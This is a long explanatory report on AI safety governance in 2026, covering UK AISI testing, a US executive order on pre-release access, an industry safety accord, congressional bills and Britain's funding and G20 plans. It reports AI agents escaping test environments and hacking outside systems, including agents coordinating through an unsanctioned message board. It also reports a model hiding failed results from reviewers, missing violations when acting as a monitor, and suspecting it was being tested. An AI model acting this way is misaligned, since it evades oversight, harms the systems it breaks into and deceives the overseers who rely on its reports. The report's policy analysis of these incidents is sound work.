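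Anthropic said in August that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI had at least started that conversation by publishing its own mistakes within a week. A company worried about its reputation might not have published them.

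### What depends on consent

UK AISI says it has priority access to top models. It has signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can still decide which version of a model to send, when to send it and how much to explain, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to send one.

The institutes also have little time for testing. UK AISI ran its Zero Energy tests on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Four days were enough for a model with a median run of about 15 hours, provided that several runs went on at once, but would have been tight for GPT-6 Astra, whose runs typically took almost two days. The voluntary 30-day preview that the US government introduced in 2026 would give testers considerably more time.

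Neither institute can block a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after the tests and rated its cyber ability "Critical", the level above the "High" it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. A "Critical" model can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI announced on December 1 that its results supported the rating. OpenAI may have been right that its safeguards made the release acceptable, but UK AISI could not have stopped the release if the safeguards had been inadequate.

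Testing has nevertheless led companies to fix vulnerabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of just patching them.

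Fixes of this kind can also last. OpenAI says it checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of internal and external testing, though it does not say which testers found them. After the summer's accidents, Anthropic, whose model had caused most of the trouble, announced further work of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A company has good commercial reasons to make such repairs, since a security flaw can harm its customers and its reputation. The repairs also cost far less than holding back a finished model.

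## The United States in 2026: voluntary previews, a company accord and a task force

The second Trump administration spent most of its first 16 months removing rules for AI companies and trying to stop the states from writing their own. It then introduced two voluntary measures. In June 2026 it invited the companies to let security agencies examine their most capable models before release. In September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, it got six companies to sign a promise to improve their safety controls.

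### Why the administration acted

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The same month, the model completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws.

If banks and hospitals can use such a model a few weeks before criminals have something similar, they can repair their software in time. Anthropic therefore gave its model to a limited group of organisations first and released a public version with more safeguards only in June, as reported in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Trump's order of June 2 follows the same reasoning but gives the government a role in choosing who gets early access.

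The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In May, several other companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

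Trump was going to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed it 12 days later. Politico reported that the original draft had asked for access up to 90 days before a model's release. The final text asks for up to 30. Otherwise the delay seems to have changed little. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, pointed out that the signed order is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22.

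After the order, between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models during cyber tests. OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

These disclosures made AI safety a political problem as well as a technical one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, before the midterm elections on November 3. In the poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

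### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order's central part, Section 3, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a voluntary framework around it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones.

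The process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether it passes the threshold.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
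4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often described them as the period before public release. The public release may come later, which would give officials more time. The order does not specify how the period works for a developer that skips the partners and sells straight to the public. Because the order says "up to 30 days", the period could also be as short as two days.

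Biden's order had used a compute threshold, which a company could check before it started training. The new benchmark avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold by measuring ability directly. But a developer has to build most of the model before anyone can test it, and cannot look up the pass mark because it is part of a classified process.

The definition also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Biden's definition had included biological weapons and evasion of human control.

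The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this order to make a company obtain permission for a release. Congress could still create such a requirement, and Trump could sign a different order at any time.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
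|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Pass a classified benchmark of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
| Main recipient | Commerce Department | Security agencies and the Treasury |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
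| Can officials stop a release? | No | No |

Trump's order therefore gives officials a chance to examine unreleased models, which Biden's order did not. Under Biden, officials could do this only through the US AI Safety Institute's separate agreements with two companies.

The rest of the order deals mostly with defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise protecting government networks and to extend security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with companies to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm reported flaws and decide which to repair first. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, so this instruction is better suited to criminals than to a company whose AI agent escapes from a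 test.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that a store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers, much as critics had said of Biden's reporting rule. The order provided no money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

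Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA would therefore be assessing how dangerous a model was while other national security agencies waited to use it. This gives the NSA good reason to want companies' cooperation, and perhaps less reason to object to a release.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

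Officials finalised the voluntary framework on August 3, the Monday after the 60-day deadline, but still had not published it in September. Outsiders could not find out which companies had joined, what the government could do with a model during the preview, or what would happen if officials found something alarming.

Some secrecy makes sense. Test questions have to stay private to be useful, and a set of realistic hacking tasks might also help attackers. Companies need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets, and the order promises this protection. None of this explains why the general terms had to be secret. UK AISI keeps many of its test questions private but still publishes how it works.

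### The pause on CAISI's reports

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, already had agreements with developers, and its staff knew how to test models, but the order barely uses it. The security agencies and the Treasury run the process, while the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

A week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the order took effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. CAISI would continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The *Journal* saw the outcome as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

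A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the newspaper that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The best evidence besides the newspaper's sources is a June 30 letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator, to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd referred to "reports" of the instruction, so he did not independently confirm it, but he took them seriously enough to ask that CAISI be free to publish again "to the extent possible".

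In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd gave commercial and strategic reasons. He argued that published evaluations help other researchers build better tests and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models, as CAISI's report on DeepSeek did in 2025. He did not object to the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI.

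OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the *Journal*'s report. A company that wants to sell its models has some interest in having a public body assess them, especially one that has mostly published criticism of the company's Chinese competitors.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, after a White House lunch with technology executives, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to reporters. He signed it along with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

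Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes a similar assessment
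- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to work to prevent their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", and to meet regularly to agree on standards. The first promise responds directly to the summer's break-ins. The reference to alignment is notable because the administration had removed the word "safety" from its testing centre's name 16 months earlier.

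Outside audits and board oversight are more specific than most of what companies promised Biden in 2023. They accepted testing by independent experts then, but nobody checked their internal controls. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had signed them but were not among the six.

The accord's weakness is that the auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, so companies need not share bad findings with the government or the public. An independent committee also has less influence in a company that one person controls, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes. Outsiders could at least check whether each company has appointed an auditor and a committee, much as Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 commitments.

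Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

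Reports that summer gave reasons to doubt how well companies police themselves. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At about the same time, Nextgov, which published Robles' article, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

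The Straits Times, citing federal election records, reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This gives the public another reason to distrust an arrangement that depends on the president and the executives keeping each other honest. It does not show that donations bought light terms, since the administration had opposed regulation from its first week.

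### A new name and a task force

Trump signed a separate order that day making "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". Trump also asked Congress to write it into law.

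The order does not change what companies must do, and existing statutes still refer to "artificial intelligence," but it could cause confusion. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and many of their warnings are about such systems. Officials who also use the word for ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail, will find those warnings harder to discuss.

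At the signing of the accord, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later, on October 4, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, whose members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The choice of Clayton fits the year's shift of AI safety work toward the intelligence agencies. In 2023 the main federal bodies for AI safety were the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST. By October 2026 the NSA was deciding which models were dangerous enough to examine, and the head of the intelligence services was leading the president's task force. These officials have secret information that NIST lacks, but their agencies are much less used to explaining their work in public.

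### Talks with China

The administration's main argument against regulation is that it would help China, so an agreement with China could in theory weaken that argument. After a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

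The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a channel for AI incidents would not require either country to accept rules for its own companies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because each feared that the other might misread an accident as an attack. An AI channel could serve the same purpose if, for example, an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network during a test.

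The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. So the dialogue and the channel are the most definite results so far, and both depend on the two governments' willingness to keep using them.

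### The bills in Congress

Congress had more proposals for a federal AI law in 2026 than in any earlier year, and at least two were bipartisan. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026) has sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. One safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

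Senate negotiators went much further in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither Biden's order nor Trump's had given officials that power. The draft, too, would override state AI laws, offering companies one strict federal law in place of many state ones.

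Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Public alarm about the break-ins seemed to have given both efforts a chance.

By September 29, the day of the accord, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By October 1, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, while two of his other bills passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single objection can stop the Senate from passing a bill quickly, so this one does not show how a full vote would have gone.

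The talks had stalled before the executives signed the accord, so it did not cause the stalemate. But it gave reluctant members of Congress a reason to wait, as voluntary agreements often do.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The most serious use of a voluntary channel so far concerned a discovery rather than a product. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government before anyone else.

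The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The government had begun to act before the announcement. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

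*The New York Times* reported that the NSA also asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

This worked well as a warning system. Two competitors reported dangerous findings, officials started protecting the most important networks, and an allied government checked the science. A quarterly report like those Biden's officials had proposed might well have arrived later.

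The pause is a harder case, because the companies and the government disagreed, or at least did not announce an agreement. The companies gave the government part of what it asked for, and it is difficult to judge from outside whether they were right. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that disclosure should be careful but research should not slow down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is strong here, since two companies had found weaknesses separately.

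The NSA also has a stake in the matter, because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and a secret weakness in widely used cryptography can help it read them. Its request may have been purely defensive, but no independent body could tell the public whether it was. The government knew about the weaknesses only because the companies chose to report them. A third company that made the same discovery would have no clear federal duty to do so.

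### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of the administration's approach argue first that it is fast. Trump's order took effect the day he signed it, and six companies signed the accord about three months after the first public reports of the break-ins, while Congress could not agree on a text. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots and might not have anticipated agents that hack their way out of a test.

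They also point to China. In the order, Trump wrote that the US leads the world in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed ones on its cyber tasks. A preview that delayed every release by 30 days would use up about 14% to 25% of that lead, and a 90-day preview about 43% to 75%, which makes the shorter period easier to defend. These figures assume that a company sits idle during the preview, when in practice it could be finishing its own safety tests.

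Finally, supporters say that companies share more when they are not afraid of punishment. A company facing large fines might consult its lawyers before contacting the NSA. Huang said at the White House that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". The cryptography findings support this view, and so does how quickly OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI had found in 2025.

### The case against them

Critics reply that a voluntary scheme works best for the companies that need it least. A developer that was behind its rivals and short of money would have the most reason to skip a 30-day preview, and the government could not compel it to take part. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to make testing before release mandatory instead.

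In practice, the government did not always leave the choice to companies. In the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service mentions the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not give the legal basis. Together with the supply chain designation, this suggests that a company refusing a request might be penalised in some other way. Pompilio notes that the law blog Lawfare titled its analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call". Such informal pressure can be effective, but a company cannot appeal against it as it could against a formal decision, and the White House may never apply it to a company with which it is on good terms.

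The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. Nobody outside the agencies involved can catch a mistake. If the benchmark is badly designed, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and get no special attention.

The Federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and specialists in AI and security, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admitted that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thought this manageable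 because the centres already have government contracts.

The Federation's second proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, should write criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Early access to the best hacking model is valuable to a bank or a power company, but the order contains no criteria for who should get it. Without published criteria, an applicant cannot tell why it was rejected, and officials could favour large or well-connected firms over the rural hospitals and community banks that are promised help elsewhere in the order.

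Both proposals are modest and would fit within the existing order. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The research centres would provide a real but limited check on the NSA's technical work, because most of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would report to the agencies, so the public would still not see the results. Letting CAISI publish again, as Budd requested, would do more to inform the public, and the administration could allow it without a new law or new money.

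## Britain in 2026: new money, limited legislation and a planned G20 agreement

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, two years after Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers. By early December his government had announced more than £400 million for AI security. It was also planning an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It had not proposed a law requiring developers to submit models for testing.

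### Pressure for rules, April to September

In the week Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment thought his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities against a tougher international environment. His predecessors' AI policy had already dealt with both. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Many governments wanted to learn from UK AISI after it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

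At home, ministers kept to the approach of the 2023 white paper. In a House of Lords debate on June 4, one peer called for principles such as transparency and accountability to be written into law, and for businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and pointed to a bill announced in May that would create "sandboxes", controlled settings in which businesses can test new products. The bill may help companies bring AI to market, but it does not address the dangers of frontier models.

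According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords on June 16 that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer then raised the American action that had cut off Anthropic's users abroad, for which Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. Britain had no say over whether British customers could keep using these models, even though it could examine them earlier than almost any other country.

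Even the early access proved unreliable. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

On September 4, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about one of the summer's break-ins. Several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked what duty anyone had to report such incidents and whether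 voluntary commitments were still enough.

Onwurah also objected to a new job for Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

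### The measures of October 12

Narayan announced the government's response on October 12. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes some work that had already begun and some that ministers were only considering.

The government's most concrete measure was using frontier AI to defend its own computers. Two pilots had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the government decided to extend the programme. Not every potential vulnerability can be exploited, so the figure is better evidence of the method's speed than of how much danger it removed.

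UK AISI was also testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This suggests that the institute had regained at least some of the access it had reportedly lost, although the Cabinet Office did not name the models. Under Trump's June order, federal officials help choose which outsiders get early access to a covered frontier model, so Britain may now need the US government's goodwill as well as that of the developers.

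UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had begun to work out how Britain should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, but had not announced a plan. Officials expect that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies they normally plan for.

The possible changes to the law were at an earlier stage. Ministers would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to protect essential services from AI, including agents that evade human control. They would also look at how people could identify and report near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm. UK AISI's accident in July would probably have counted as a near miss.

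Parliament had still not passed the bill at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill would toughen security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These bodies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for cutting corners. The government planned an amendment that would commit it only to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services.

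The bill is not well suited to regulating frontier AI, because its duties fall mainly on organisations that run essential services. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and disrupted a hospital's systems, the hospital might have to report the disruption, but the developer might have no such duty unless ministers widened the bill considerably.

The government also promised to support AI verification, a young field that develops ways to check companies' claims about how they built and tested a system. It planned to give details "in the coming months". *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a blog post by tomsmilton, presents the field as the next early investment, after UK AISI, that could bring Britain economic growth and international influence. Verification could be especially useful for an international agreement, because governments are more likely to accept limits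 if they can check that others comply.

Narayan told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, though no British law yet required this. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The Cabinet Office said that the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce led the government's wider work on both the benefits and risks of AI. This is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce, which had a similar name.

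### What the new money pays for

The Treasury announced its AI package on October 24, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these items under AI security:

| Programme | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Using AI to detect and track biological threats | £100 million |
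| Other biosecurity work | Surveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens | £65 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund | £60 million |
| **Total** | | **£415 million** |

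The same package included money for other purposes, such as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

A month later, the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had allocated "another £500 million" to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The October items total £85 million less than the £500 million. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention biosecurity, and if the £500 million excludes it, the gap grows to £250 million, because UK AISI and the two cyber programmes total only £250 million. Some of the difference may be for schools, hospitals and councils, which have no separate item in the October list.

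The £120 million for UK AISI (about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is more than the £100 million its predecessor started with in 2023. The Treasury's list does not include the number of years the funding covers, so it is hard to tell how much the institute's yearly budget will grow.

Most of the other money is for using AI as a defence, not for making AI itself safer. This is a sensible response to better hacking tools, because fixing the weaknesses in a hospital's network makes it safer no matter who built the model attacking it. But it does little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

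OpenAI and Anthropic will give the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's contribution. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will be partners. The credits are worth less to the lab than cash because it can spend them only on the two companies' products, and they presumably cost the companies less than their list price. Ministers presented the credits as a vote of confidence in Britain. The credits will also make a second public body concerned with AI risks dependent on companies whose models UK AISI tests.

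### The letter of November 29

UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on November 29, and he asked them to publish the four-page letter the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

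Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If AI does more of the research, progress could speed up while people become less able to follow what the systems are doing.

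The directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development continued on its current course.

Some of their evidence came from the companies. According to extracts quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That increase is striking even if the measure is rough, since it depends on what Anthropic means by "led". The two companies' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI's measures the value of the computing its agents used, which could be high even if much of their work was poor.

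The institute's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give more direct evidence about oversight. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought. Perhaps the written reasoning made the violations look justified. If so, one AI system would be a poor check on another. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

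These results support the claim that current oversight methods have serious gaps. They are weaker evidence about whether capabilities will outpace oversight, which depends on how quickly both improve.

### Burnham's evidence and the Manchester Compact

On November 30 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words about uncertainty, and called the present moment a "tipping point". But he also said that AI did not mean "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

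Burnham spoke a few days after a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack on the department suggested the use of AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.

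He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. That evening Downing Street published a two-page letter to the MPs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Burnham wants other countries to agree on four principles, which he calls guardrails:

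- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These would become a G20 agreement called the Manchester Compact, after the city where Burnham will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. He told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act, so UK AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other governments.

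The second and third principles could require real changes from developers, depending on the final text. Britain has not yet put either into law. Other governments may ask why they should promise incident reporting and independent checks when the country proposing them still relies on companies' consent.

### How far the ambition of 2023 has returned

Like Sunak, who wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, Burnham wants Britain to bring other countries together. He announced the plan in September, around the time of his speech to the United Nations, and presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

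Burnham wants countries to agree on common standards, which each would presumably apply at home, but he has not proposed a global regulator. Davey is the politician closest to Sunak's original idea. He called for a pause in AI development and suggested that Britain could host a global agency to prevent "reckless" development (Alencar, 2026, *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*).

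Burnham's proposed compact would go further than the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which recorded shared worries, by addressing what developers should disclose and who should check their work. Burnham also has better evidence of the risks than Sunak had at the 2023 summit, which discussed what future models might do. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies during tests.

The diplomacy may be harder because the G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so either could block a text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A smaller group of that kind would be easier to assemble and would resemble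 the "middle powers" Kendall had in mind in April, but without the US and China it would leave out the governments with the most power over frontier developers.

Burnham may also change his plans. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) wrote that the timeline "could shift dramatically", judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

### Whether UK AISI should have legal powers

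The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own and no legal right to access AI models. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its remit, as they did in 2025, or close it without asking Parliament.

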